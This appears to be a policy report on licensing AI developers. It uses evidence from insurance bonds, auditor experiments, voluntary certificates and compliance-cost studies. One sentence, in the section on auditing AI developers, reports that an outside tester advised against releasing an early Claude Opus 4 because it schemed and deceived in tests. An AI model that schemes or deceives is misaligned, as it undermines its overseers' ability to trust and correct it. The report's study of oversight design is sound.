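Several companies have kept AI products out of the European Union for a time without moving their business. Google opened its chatbot Bard to users in about 180 countries in May 2023 but left out the EU. Ireland's data protection regulator said in June that it had not received the privacy assessment it needed. Bard launched in the EU in July, with added privacy controls.

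Apple announced in June 2024 that it would not release Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features, on iPhones in the EU that year. It blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires large platforms to work with rivals' products, and said complying could compromise users' privacy and security. It released the features there in spring 2025.

Meta took a harder line in July 2024, saying it would not release its coming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU, citing unpredictable regulation. The licence for Llama 3.2, released that September, gave people living in the EU and companies based there no rights to the multimodal versions, though it let Europeans use products that other companies had built with them. In June 2024, Meta had paused its plan to train models on Europeans' public posts after a request from the Irish regulator.

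These cases show that companies will delay or withhold a product from a very large market when they dislike its rules or are not ready to meet them. They also show that the market remains attractive, since Google and Apple both launched there within a year and none of the three companies stopped doing business in the EU. Refusing to sign the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models is different, because a company can refuse and keep selling there.

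These delays are weak evidence about how developers would react to a safety licence. The rules in dispute mainly concerned privacy and competition, and none of the three companies was refusing a test for dangerous abilities. A company that wants looser rules also has a reason to blame them for delays with other causes, such as translation or limited computing capacity. Products that companies changed to meet EU rules and launched on time attract much less attention than those they held back.

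The delays also don't reveal which developers are committed to safety. A committed developer may need three months to finish its privacy assessment, while an opportunist may wait the same three months hoping the rules will change. Their behaviour afterwards is more informative. Google added controls before launching, which is at least evidence that the rules affected its product. A company that waits for the law to weaken and then launches an unchanged product has given the regulator no sign that it would accept the burden of complying.

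Withholding a product from a market may also do little to protect people there. Llama's licence restricted what Europeans could legally do with the multimodal models, but the weights were available to download elsewhere, and anyone willing to ignore the licence could copy them. If such a model were dangerous, an EU licence that led its developer to stay away would have kept it from law-abiding users without removing the danger.

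## Natural experiments with bonds and compulsory insurance

A licensing authority can also demand proof that an applicant could pay for the harm it causes. American states have required this of oil drillers and petrol stations, many of which had too few assets to pay damages. These cases are the closest real tests of whether liability can separate safe firms from risky ones, because an insurer charges more to a firm that it expects to do more damage. Education requirements don't vary with risk in this way, since an extra year of study takes a careless accountant as long as a careful one. Each firm then decides whether staying in business is worth the premium.

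### Texas makes its drillers insure

Operators have to plug oil wells that have stopped producing, because open wells can leak into groundwater. An operator with few assets could instead let the business fold and leave an "orphan" well to the state. In June 2001 the Texas legislature voted to make every operator post a bond, which pays the state if the operator defaults, or provide similar security. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), insurers based premiums on an operator's safety history and its ability to pay for environmental damage.

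Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used Texas records to study the effects of the state's bond requirement. The rule took effect in March 2002, but it applied to each operator only when its annual licence came up for renewal. The Railroad Commission, which regulates oil and gas in Texas, set the renewal months, so one operator had to comply at once while a similar one had until February 2003. Boomhower could therefore compare operators with and without bonds in the same month. Operators with different renewal months had similar output and numbers of leases.

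Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”* gives the share of operators that left the industry in each 12-month period from March to February.

| Operators by size | 2001 | 2002 (rule phased in) | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
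| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

Overall, the rule raised the exit rate by five to seven percentage points, from a base of about 10%. A comparison with operators in neighbouring Louisiana gives a similar estimate of 7.5 points. Some of these operators may have left only slightly earlier than they would have anyway, since fewer than usual left in 2003.

The American Economic Association reports that the operators with the worst environmental records were among those that left. Other operators took over most of their better wells. Among the smallest 60% of operators, 12.8% of the most productive leases went to a new operator in the year of the rule, compared with 3.9% in the surrounding years. Small operators' output fell by about 5% when the rule took effect for them. Boomhower found that most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records. The rest had come from expensive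 wells that may have done more harm than good.

Damage also fell after the rule. The number of wells abandoned by operators leaving the industry dropped from about 16 a month to about three. Boomhower puts the harm from each orphan well at roughly $120,000, mostly from polluted groundwater, though this figure depends on strong assumptions. At that value, the reduction was worth about $19 million a year. Breaches of water-protection rules fell by about a quarter across the state, with no meaningful change among large operators. Blowouts (uncontrolled releases from a well) fell by 69% per active drilling rig, or by 51% after allowing for the change in Louisiana.

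The evidence on breaches and blowouts is weaker than the evidence on exit because it comes from comparing the years before and after the law passed in June 2001, rather than operators with different renewal months. Operators may have cleaned up early because insurers were about to examine their records, but something else could have changed at the same time. Boomhower checked the other rules the state introduced for drillers in 2001 and 2002 and found them mostly procedural.

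### Fuel tanks in Michigan

Petrol stations store fuel in underground tanks that can corrode and leak. Federal rules issued in 1988 required tank owners to show they could pay for a leak, either by buying at least $1 million of insurance or by joining a state fund. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up funds that charged a flat fee, typically about $100 a tank, whatever the tank's condition. By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois were insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax to rescue its fund, while Michigan closed its fund to new claims and made owners buy private insurance from July 1995.

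The insurers based their prices on risk. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2009) gives one company's prices as an example. A new double-walled tank cost $185 a year to insure, and a single-walled tank more than 35 years old cost $1,850. Owners got 10% off for each extra safeguard, such as an advanced leak detector, and paid 10% to 20% more after a leak.

The table shows reported leaks a year for every 100 facilities.

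| | 1990–94 | 1996–2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan, all facilities (including closed ones) | 6.51 | 2.56 |
| Illinois, all facilities (including closed ones) | 5.23 | 2.82 |
| Michigan, facilities open throughout | 8.08 | 3.51 |
| Illinois, facilities open throughout | 6.27 | 3.72 |

Leaks fell everywhere, partly because federal rules required owners to upgrade old tanks by the end of 1998, but they fell by over 20% more in Michigan. Yin and colleagues estimate that the switch to private insurance prevented more than 3,000 leaks in eight years and saved about $400 million in clean-up costs. Michigan started with more old tanks, so it had more room to improve, but its leak rate ended up below that of Illinois, which catching up alone would not explain. Owners with private insurance might also have hidden leaks to avoid higher premiums. Yin and colleagues think this unlikely because inspectors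 examine the site whenever a tank is removed, and the fine for failing to report a suspected leak is $11,000 a day.

Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, also found that insurance reduced releases from fuel tanks. They point out that regulators lack the staff to check every firm's safety practices but can easily check whether a firm is insured, which leaves the insurer with the harder job of finding out how safe the firm is.

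### Driving out risky firms or improving the rest

Insurance can reduce accidents by driving risky firms out, which is sorting, or by making the remaining firms more careful. The Texas results combine sorting with a change in behaviour. The worst operators left, but orphan wells also fell because more of the departing operators dealt with their wells before leaving.

About half of Michigan's extra improvement over Illinois came from stations that stayed open throughout, which reduced their leaks faster than similar stations in Illinois. They also cut the number of tanks in use by 16%, while the number at Illinois stations barely changed. Insurance prices gave owners a reason to replace old tanks. An owner of three 25-year-old tanks could save about $3,300 a year in premiums by replacing them, while doing the work a year sooner cost around $2,700.

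The other half of the improvement came from stations that closed. Between 1990 and 2003, the share of stations still operating fell by 56 percentage points in Michigan and 57 in Illinois, but the stations that closed in Michigan had leaked almost twice as often as those that closed in Illinois. Part of that gap existed before the insurance rule. Closures explain more of the improvement when Michigan is compared with Indiana, whose records are less complete.

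Insurers sorted these stations by features they could inspect, such as a tank's age and number of walls, so they did not need to know whether the owner cared about groundwater. An indifferent owner who bought new tanks to save money got the same low premium as a conscientious one, and the public was equally safe. An AI insurer could likewise use prices to make opportunists take precautions that it can verify.

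### Careful firms that left too

The operators that left Texas had worse records on average, but that doesn't mean they were all careless. Before the rule, only about 8% of departing operators had abandoned any wells. This is probably an underestimate, because the state had since plugged some orphan wells and removed them from its list, but most departing operators still seem to have plugged their wells or passed them on. Among the smallest fifth of operators, about 12 more in every 100 left in 2002 than the year before, and it's unlikely that all of these additional operators were careless.

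A fifth of Texas operators had revenue of less than about $27,000 a year, so even a modest premium could put them out of business. Because insurers considered an operator's assets as well as its safety history, a careful operator with little money could pay more than an equally careful large one. Underwriting costs can also push the price of cover above the expected cost of plugging the wells.

Michigan's insurers based premiums on the tank and its leak history, and there is little sign that they drove out careful small stations. Private cover added roughly $1,000 to $3,000 a year to a station's costs, too little to close a sound business. The federal equipment standards, which applied in all three states, probably closed far more small stations. An AI insurance rule would therefore be easier on small safety-committed developers if premiums reflected what a model can do and how the developer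 tests it, rather than the developer's wealth.

Texas also lost little when a careful operator left, because another firm could take over the well. A small AI developer is harder to replace if its value lies in competing with larger companies or in trying a different approach to safety.

### Why AI harm is harder to price

Insurers could price insurance for fuel tanks because the three states had records of about 236,000 tanks, thousands of leaks and an average clean-up cost of about $125,000. Catastrophic AI accidents have no comparable record. In a study of corporate customers by the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, generative AI failed three of nine standard tests of whether insurers can cover a risk. Two of the failures concerned the size of the largest possible loss and the insurer's lack of information about its customers (Allen, 2026, *The Insurance Industry’s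 Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*).

AI losses so far range from the 812 Canadian dollars that Air Canada had to pay over its chatbot's false promise to the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay to settle copyright claims. An insurer cannot work out a typical claim from figures like these. Allen also points out that a fault in one widely used model could hit thousands of policyholders at once. Insurers rely on most customers not having an accident in the same year, which is more likely to hold for tanks because one leaking tank does not make the others leak.

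The largest AI losses may be more than insurers can pay. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reports an estimate by AIUC, a company that insures AI, that a catastrophe could cause about $100 billion in direct damage. Anthropic warned investors in October 2026 that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Both companies have an interest in the subject, since AIUC sells cover and Anthropic's filing is meant to protect it from shareholder complaints, but neither claim looks far-fetched.

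Security for ordinary oil damage is also too small. In the 15 states that produce nearly all American oil and gas, the money set aside covers less than 2% of the projected cost of cleaning up wells, according to ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry's Slow Death*. The Texas rule suggests that even a small security requirement can separate careful firms from careless ones, because each operator has to find a backer. But the public would still pay for most of the damage from a large accident.

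### What AI insurance covers in 2026

Many ordinary business insurance policies do not mention AI, which leaves customers and insurers to argue about cover after a loss. In September 2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) described a divided market with no clear standard. According to the law firm Fenwick, insurers are now adding explicit terms about AI, more often to exclude cover than to promise it.

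Allen reports that more than 60 American property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and that state insurance commissioners have approved over 80% of such requests. W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a customer could lose cover merely because a claimant asserted that AI was involved. Lucas (2026) reports in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* that by November, exclusions were spreading through general liability and professional policies, and most customers had not checked theirs. John Doyle, the chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned in October that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

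Specialist insurers do sell AI cover. CFC added it to seven of its product lines in June 2026, and Armilla, Testudo and AIUC also offer policies. Their limits reach only $25 million to $50 million per customer. Much of this cover is for businesses that use AI, while a licence would require cover for the companies that build the models. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover. That would not be enough in the running example, where liability kept the opportunist out only if a developer had more than $500 million at stake.

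Some cover already depends on an assessment. Munich Re evaluated an AI tool for screening mortgages and insures its performance, and underwriters at Beazley ask customers how they govern AI before insuring them. These checks help decide who gets cover, but they don't amount to a price list that takes 10% off for a better leak detector. Questionnaires also rely on customers' own answers, and Allen says that underwriters cannot yet independently verify how their customers use AI. In a 2025 survey of 144 people in the Lloyd's of London insurance market, most answers were based on opinion because insurers collected little data on customers' use of AI.

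If a licence required full insurance today, insurers might refuse to cover any developer, committed or not, but a licence that required only the cover available would let nearly everyone in. Allen proposes that the federal government share catastrophic AI losses with insurers, as it does for terrorism. That could make larger policies possible, but charging every developer the same for the government's share would repeat the mistake of the state tank funds. The fee would have to rise with the danger of the developer's models and fall when an outside inspection confirmed good safety work, which would require inspectors the government could trust.

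## Audit experiments and studies of voluntary certificates

Insurers and regulators need inspectors who report what they find, but in most industries the company under inspection chooses and pays the inspector. A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat measured how much this arrangement distorted reports and tested an alternative.

### When a factory hires its own auditor

A 1996 court order requires many of Gujarat's more polluting factories to file an environmental audit every year. Each factory hires a private audit firm, which visits three times a year, measures pollution in the factory's wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. An audit firm may work for the same factory for no more than three years in a row, and the regulator can strike off auditors that file false reports.

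These safeguards did not remove the conflict of interest. Auditors known for leniency would win customers from those known for strict readings. A factory and its auditor could also agree on the results beforehand, which left neither with a reason to pay for measurements. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that factories paid about $480 for an audit on average, although a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about $800. The regulator trusted the reports so little that it barely reviewed them.

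Duflo and colleagues checked the auditors' reports by sending engineers from independent colleges to repeat some of the measurements without warning. Auditors had reported 7% of factories above the limit for soot and dust from boilers, but the engineers found 59% above it. Auditors also reported 73% of factories at 75% to 100% of the limit, where the engineers found only 19%. A reading in that range shows compliance without looking suspiciously good. Across all pollutants, about 44% of the engineers' readings broke the limit, compared with about 15% of the auditors', so roughly two-thirds of the breaches went unreported.

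### Four changes to the audit market

The experiment covered 473 small and medium-sized factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. Duflo and colleagues picked about half of them at random and changed how their audits worked for two years:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, whatever it reported.
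- Engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half of auditors earned about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met a limit. Some audit firms worked in both halves of the experiment at once, and the same firm reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so better auditors joining the scheme would not explain the drop. A regulator may therefore get more honest reports by changing how it assigns, pays and checks auditors, without first identifying the honest ones. Some false reporting remained, as auditors under the new rules still placed 39% of factories just under the soot limit, compared with 14% in the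 engineers' readings.

In the running example of a licence, auditors found a breach at 25% of opportunists, each breach brought a $240 million penalty, and an opportunist lost $10 million by applying. If auditors hid two-thirds of the breaches, as in Gujarat's ordinary system, the expected penalty would fall from $60 million to $20 million, and the opportunist would apply because it would gain $30 million. After the changes, Gujarat's auditors hid about one breach in seven. At that rate the opportunist would still stay out, but it would lose only about $1 million by applying.

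Factories responded to the more honest audits by polluting less. About six months after the last audit visit, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the factories under the new rules. The fall came mainly from wastewater and from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator was much more likely to act harshly against large violations. It threatened closure or cut off power in fewer than 10% of cases where a factory was less than 50% over a limit, but in more than 70% of cases where a factory exceeded the limit tenfold.

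The size of the fall depends partly on a few extreme readings. Capping the top 1% cuts the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations, though Duflo and colleagues think these readings are genuine because the factories had long records of violations. They tentatively estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of $7,300. The system ran for only two years, and the engineers who checked the auditors might eventually have begun to collude with them.

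The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because every factory in the scheme got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy began to affect auditors' pay, which suggests that the bonus helped. The changes also seem to depend on one another. A higher fee without checks would be extra profit for a dishonest auditor, and checks would be less effective if factories could still choose the most lenient auditor.

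### Privacy seals that attracted worse websites

Voluntary certificates have another weakness besides this conflict of interest, because companies choose whether to apply. If the certifier checks little, committed and opportunistic companies can both get the certificate, a pooling outcome. The certificate may even attract the companies it ought to exclude, because an unknown or distrusted company may gain a lot from it, while one with a good name may gain almost nothing.

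Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, found this pattern among websites carrying a privacy seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known certifier of its kind. The study judged about half a million popular sites using data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested sites automatically. SiteAdvisor gave each sign-up form a different email address to see how much junk mail followed, and checked for spyware by installing the programs that sites offered.

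Of the 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal, 5.4% were untrustworthy by this measure, compared with 2.5% of sites without one. A seal should increase a visitor's trust only if trustworthy sites are more likely to hold it than untrustworthy ones. In Edelman's data, about 17 in every 10,000 trustworthy sites held the seal, but about 38 in every 10,000 untrustworthy ones did. A visitor who knew nothing else about a site should therefore have trusted it less after seeing the seal.

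Complicated sites have more ways to fail an automated test and may be more likely to seek a seal. When Edelman compared only sites that offered downloads or sign-up forms, the gap shrank but remained statistically significant. The journal version, *Adverse Selection in Online ‘Trust’ Certifications and Search Results* (Edelman, 2011), reports the same main finding.

The problem seems to have grown with the programme. Edelman checked how sites on old membership lists later behaved. None of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 proved untrustworthy, but 3.4% of those on the January 2006 list did. A certifier that starts with well-known, reliable members can build a reputation that worse companies later pay to share. The seal can remain profitable as long as some customers are slow to notice the decline or never do.

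TRUSTe disputed the study. It argued that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy and tended to rate sites too harshly, and that two of the four certified sites Edelman had singled out had left the programme. TRUSTe had listed a third by mistake. Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, as the paper discloses. SiteAdvisor measured something different from TRUSTe's rules, which allowed a certified site to send hundreds of emails a week. But visitors probably took the seal as a sign of general good conduct, and by that standard it was misleading.

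Only 3 of the 287 sites certified by a rival seal, BBBOnLine, were untrustworthy, compared with about 7 expected at the rate for other sites. The numbers are too small to conclude that BBBOnLine's members were better than average, but there is no sign of the adverse selection found at TRUSTe.

### A chemical industry code without penalties

A poisonous gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, and by the end of the decade American opinion of the whole chemical industry was very low. The industry's trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme every member had to adopt. Its codes listed over 100 management practices but set no pollution targets. Members assessed their own progress and sent in a report signed by the chief executive.

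*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme with other chemical companies, using records of toxic emissions from 3,606 American facilities between 1987 and 1996. The study weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same line of business. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members, as were large companies and those with famous brands.

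Many of these dirtier companies had belonged to the association before the programme existed, and they might have stayed for its lobbying rather than to benefit from the programme's reputation. King and Lenox did not find that dirty companies rushed to join after 1990, but the companies that did join were also dirtier than their peers.

Members did not cut their emissions faster than other companies. After 1990, the average non-member's yearly reduction in emissions grew by about 11 percentage points, while the average member's grew by about 2. On a measure that compared each company with its industry, members improved more slowly, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make their emissions look higher. The firmest conclusion is that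 the programme did not make its members improve faster than non-members.

King and Lenox suggest that membership hid the differences between careful and careless companies, because all of them followed a shared code. Without the programme, each company would have answered public pressure in its own way, and outsiders could have learned something from how they responded. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, adds that the costs of failing to self-regulate often fall on the whole industry, so each company is tempted to leave the effort to others.

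The chemical association had no strong penalties, and a board member described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". American competition law often limits how far companies can punish a rival through a trade association, and an association of AI developers would face the same limits. The nuclear power industry's own inspection body could turn to a regulator. It twice passed its findings on a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. By 2002 the chemical association had replaced its codes and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

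### ISO 14001, a more successful certificate

ISO 14001 is a standard for how an organisation manages its effects on the environment. The International Organization for Standardization launched it in 1996. To get a certificate, a factory must review its environmental practices, plan improvements, decide who is responsible for them and pass an audit. Like the Responsible Care codes, the standard covers management and sets no limit on pollution.

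*Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) covers 3,709 American factories regulated under the Clean Air Act, 151 of which had the certificate by the end of 2001. Potoski and Prakash measured the share of 2000 and 2001 that each factory spent in breach of air pollution rules. After allowing for past breaches, inspections, size and the kinds of factory that sought certification, they estimated that the certificate cut time in breach by 7.7 percentage points, or nearly a month a year.

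The simple averages were much closer, with certified factories in breach 11.4% of the time and others 12.5%. Most of the estimated benefit therefore depends on how the model adjusts for which factories joined. For this adjustment, Potoski and Prakash assume that a factory's past emissions affected its later compliance only by making it more or less likely to seek the certificate. That may be wrong, since heavy polluters may also find the rules harder to meet. A companion study, *Covenants with weak swords*, found that certified factories also reduced their emissions more than others did.

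Factories that had been in breach about half the time were the most likely to join, and those that had always or never been in breach were the least likely. The certificate therefore did not attract the worst factories, but it did not identify the best ones either, perhaps because a factory with a perfect record had little to gain from it. A committed AI developer with a strong reputation might skip a voluntary certificate for the same reason.

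The good results are surprising because factories choose and pay their own ISO 14001 auditors, as they did in Gujarat. One difference is that government inspectors also checked the American factories, so an auditor's false report would not have hidden a breach from the regulator. Potoski and Prakash do not claim that the certificate would still work if public regulation were weaker.

### What separated the better programmes

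| Programme | Who checked members | Cost to join | What happened to bad members |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | Mostly the members themselves | Up to $7,999 a year | Two lost the seal in ten years |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | The certifier, which also required a good complaints record | Up to $7,000 a year | Not reported |
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | The members themselves | Membership of the trade association | The association expelled nobody for breaking the codes |
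| ISO 14001 | Usually an outside auditor, every year | $25,000 to over $100,000 per factory at the start | No clear way to punish them |

Outside checks have the strongest support. TRUSTe and Responsible Care relied on members' own reports, while BBBOnLine and ISO 14001 used outside reviewers. Thorough checking was slow, however. When BBBOnLine closed its privacy programme to new applicants, it had a backlog and had issued only 631 certificates. A licensing authority with a handful of frontier developers would not have that problem, but it might if it also licensed hundreds of smaller firms.

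A fee alone does not seem to sort applicants, as the theory predicts when everyone pays the same. TRUSTe and BBBOnLine charged nearly the same, yet only TRUSTe's members were clearly worse than average. Most of the expense of ISO 14001 came from building a management system, and a factory that already had part of one would have spent less. This is closer to the single-crossing condition. The audits could also uncover breaches that a regulator might punish, a risk that was greatest for factories with breaches to hide.

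The evidence on expulsion is less clear. TRUSTe almost never withdrew a seal, and it did not require any member to change its practices after 3,416 complaints over several years. A threat that a certifier never carries out is unlikely to deter anyone. But ISO 14001 also had weak penalties and still did better, so regular outside audits may matter more than expulsion.

None of the four studies tested whether it helps to publish the names of companies that a certifier turned down. The Gujarat experiment gives one reason to expect that it would. About three in ten factories filed no audit report in a given year, although the regulator could close them for it, and Duflo and colleagues found signs that the dirtiest factories were among them. Someone who read only the completed audits would have thought the industry cleaner than it was. Publishing refusals would also make it harder for companies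 to shop around for a lenient certifier. Edelman suggests a related step, making certifiers publish the complaints they receive about their members.

### How outsiders audit AI developers

AI developers can mostly choose who examines them, although some new laws will require audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that most outside assessments use only public information and products that anyone can buy. Developers usually grant deeper access under private contracts whose terms are rarely public, and they can influence what the assessors examine, when they do it and what they publish. In Gujarat, factories at least had to let the auditor in three times a year and use a standard report form.

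Conflicts of interest in AI testing come from assessors' need for access to models as well as from money. Developers pay some testing companies directly. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, and the UK government funds its AI Security Institute. But neither can test an unreleased model unless the developer agrees to provide it. An assessor that publishes a harsh report may worry about being refused access next time, much as a strict auditor in Gujarat would have worried about losing a customer. A central fund for AI audits would therefore have to come with a right of access.

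How much an assessor can learn depends on their level of access. The shallowest kind, black-box access, lets an assessor send requests to a finished model and read the answers. Deeper access might include the model's reasoning, a version without its safeguards, its internal workings, or the developer's records of training and incidents. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) cites a 2024 paper titled *Black-box access is insufficient for rigorous AI audits*. Distinguishing a committed developer from an opportunist requires evidence of whether the company cut its tests short or ignored a warning from its own staff. Although an engineer can learn what a factory releases by sampling its wastewater, an AI assessor who sees only a model's answers learns little about this conduct.

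*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes audits of the whole organisation, not just one model. Auditors would use secure access to non-public information to verify a company's safety and security claims, and would keep monitoring the company during development and after release.

Publication also depends on the developer. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5 before METR published it in August 2025. Developers do sometimes publish unfavourable findings. In May 2025 Anthropic published advice from Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4 because of how often it schemed and deceived in tests. Anthropic did not release that version, so publishing the advice did the company less harm than a bad report on a finished product would have. By October 2026 Reuters was reporting a fight over what independent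 reviews of AI companies should make public.

An AI regulator could copy most of the Gujarat scheme. Developers would pay into a common fund, the regulator would choose the auditor and set a fee that covers thorough work, and government testers would repeat a random fifth of the tests without warning. The testers would have to use the same version of the model as the auditor, or a change in the model could look like an auditor's mistake.

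Random assignment would be harder because few organisations can test frontier models, and each would need time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where this learning takes a long time. They also note that auditors in a market with few firms have more to lose from a damaged reputation, though they doubt this is enough without public oversight.

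Paying auditors for accuracy would suit tests that produce a number, such as the rate at which a model's safeguards fail, because a second tester can measure the same thing. It would suit judgements less well, because auditors who earned a bonus for agreeing with a second opinion on whether managers take safety seriously would have a reason to guess what the other auditor was going to write.

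## Cost studies: what fixed rules do to small entrants

To be audited on safety, a developer needs written procedures, test records and staff who can answer questions. Much of this costs a small company nearly as much as a large one. According to The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), a model that cost €61 million to build would need about €0.8 million of extra compliance work, and one that cost €2 billion would need about €1.4 million. The larger project costs 33 times as much to build but less than twice as much to bring into compliance. If a start-up that spent €10 million on a model also had to spend €0.8 million on compliance, its costs would rise by about 8%.

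Fixed costs also make a licence worse at separating committed developers from opportunists. In the running example, compliance costs a committed developer $40 million and an opportunist $100 million. If the regulator adds $60 million of paperwork for both, the costs become $100 million and $160 million. The conditions can then separate the two types only if the highest licence value is at most 1.6 times the lowest, down from 2.5 times. At the new ratio, conditions that deter an opportunist whose licence is worth $1 billion would also shut out committed developers whose licences are worth less than $625 million, up from $400 million.

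### Apps that left after a privacy law

AI safety rules are too new for anyone to measure how many entrants they keep out, but the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. It covers firms anywhere that handle EU residents' personal data. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of annual revenue, whichever is larger, so even a firm with almost no revenue risks a fine of up to €20 million.

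*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in the Google Play Store from 2016 to 2019. The store had 2.8 million apps in late 2017, and that number fell by about a third within a year. About 600,000 apps disappeared in the quarter when GDPR took effect, compared with 100,000 in a usual quarter. The apps that left had accounted for only about 3% of usage, so users probably lost little.

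The GDPR did more harm by deterring new apps than by driving out existing ones. After it took effect, the number of new apps fell by 47%, and the number that went on to reach 100,000 installations fell by 40%. If developers had known which apps would fail, they would have dropped those, and the number of successes would hardly have changed. Janßen and colleagues estimate that the loss of new apps would eventually cut the value consumers get from apps by about a third. An AI regulator can't assume that the start-ups it prices out would have stayed unimportant.

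It is less certain how much of this the law caused, because GDPR reaches developers worldwide and Janßen and colleagues had no untreated comparison group. In the year after it took effect, 42% of apps from EU developers left the store, but so did between 38% and 50% of apps from developers in Israel, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and Taiwan. These similar rates could mean either that the law affected developers everywhere or that something else was removing apps. Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) argued in a response that, without a control group, the paper probably overestimates the effect on exits.

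The timing suggests that the law was a cause of the exits. They peaked in the quarter when it took effect, and Google's own purges of intrusive apps came well before or after. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. The survey missed developers who had already given up. The fall in new apps is harder to attribute to the law, because it began before May 2018 on both Google's and Apple's stores. Developers may have been anticipating the law, or the market may have been maturing.

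The law did affect the apps it targeted more than others. About 30% of apps that asked for sensitive permissions, such as access to a user's location or contacts, left within a quarter, compared with 16% of those that asked for none. But 16% is about four times the usual rate for all apps. Since roughly half of all apps asked for sensitive permissions, about a third of those that left had asked for none. New apps also became somewhat less intrusive, though part of that change continued an earlier trend.

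### Websites that kept their biggest suppliers

A rule can also hurt small firms through their customers. Websites pay outside vendors to sell advertising, host videos and count visitors, and GDPR made it riskier to share visitors' data with these vendors. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) recorded which vendors more than 27,000 popular websites used during 2018, visiting each site as a French user would. A week after GDPR took effect, websites were using 15% fewer vendors. They were more likely to keep the largest ones, so concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%. Google and Facebook drove the increase. Johnson and colleagues suggest websites may see large vendors as offering better products or less legal risk.

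Johnson and colleagues can most safely attribute the immediate drop in vendor use to the law, because three-quarters of it came within two days of the deadline. By the end of 2018, vendor numbers and concentration had returned to their earlier levels, except in advertising, where websites still used 6% fewer vendors and the market was 6% more concentrated. Possible explanations for the recovery include that vendor use had already been growing for years, and that websites may have stopped worrying because regulators fined nobody in this industry until the end of 2020. *Privacy and Market Concentration*, the version published in 2023, reports the same initial changes.

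Customers could treat AI developers the same way. If the law exempted small developers from licensing, a hospital or bank might still prefer a licensed supplier, even if an exempt one took more care. A small, safety-committed developer should therefore be able to apply for a licence even if it is exempt.

### What AI rules are expected to cost

Most estimates of the cost of complying with AI rules come from organisations with a position on those rules. The newest estimate for the EU AI Act is in ACT | The App Association's *What European Startups and SMEs Should Know* (2026), which cites European Commission assessments of the cost for a single high-risk product. An amendment had just moved the deadlines for many high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), but the association notes that a later deadline does not make compliance cheaper.

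Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, asked language models to estimate the work that several proposed US rules would require. *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill* (Rinehart, 2025) contains the newest estimate. *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, 2025) covers New York's RAISE Act, which applies to frontier developers, and *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) covers a proposed federal rule that would have made companies report on their most advanced models. The table lists the newest estimates first.

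| Rule | Estimated cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, one high-risk product (August 2026) | Hundreds of thousands of euros | Commission assessments |
| California bill on automated decisions (September 2025) | $2m–$6m per firm over ten years | Four language models |
| New York's RAISE Act, June 2025 draft | 1,070–2,810 hours in the first year, then 280–1,600 a year | Language models |
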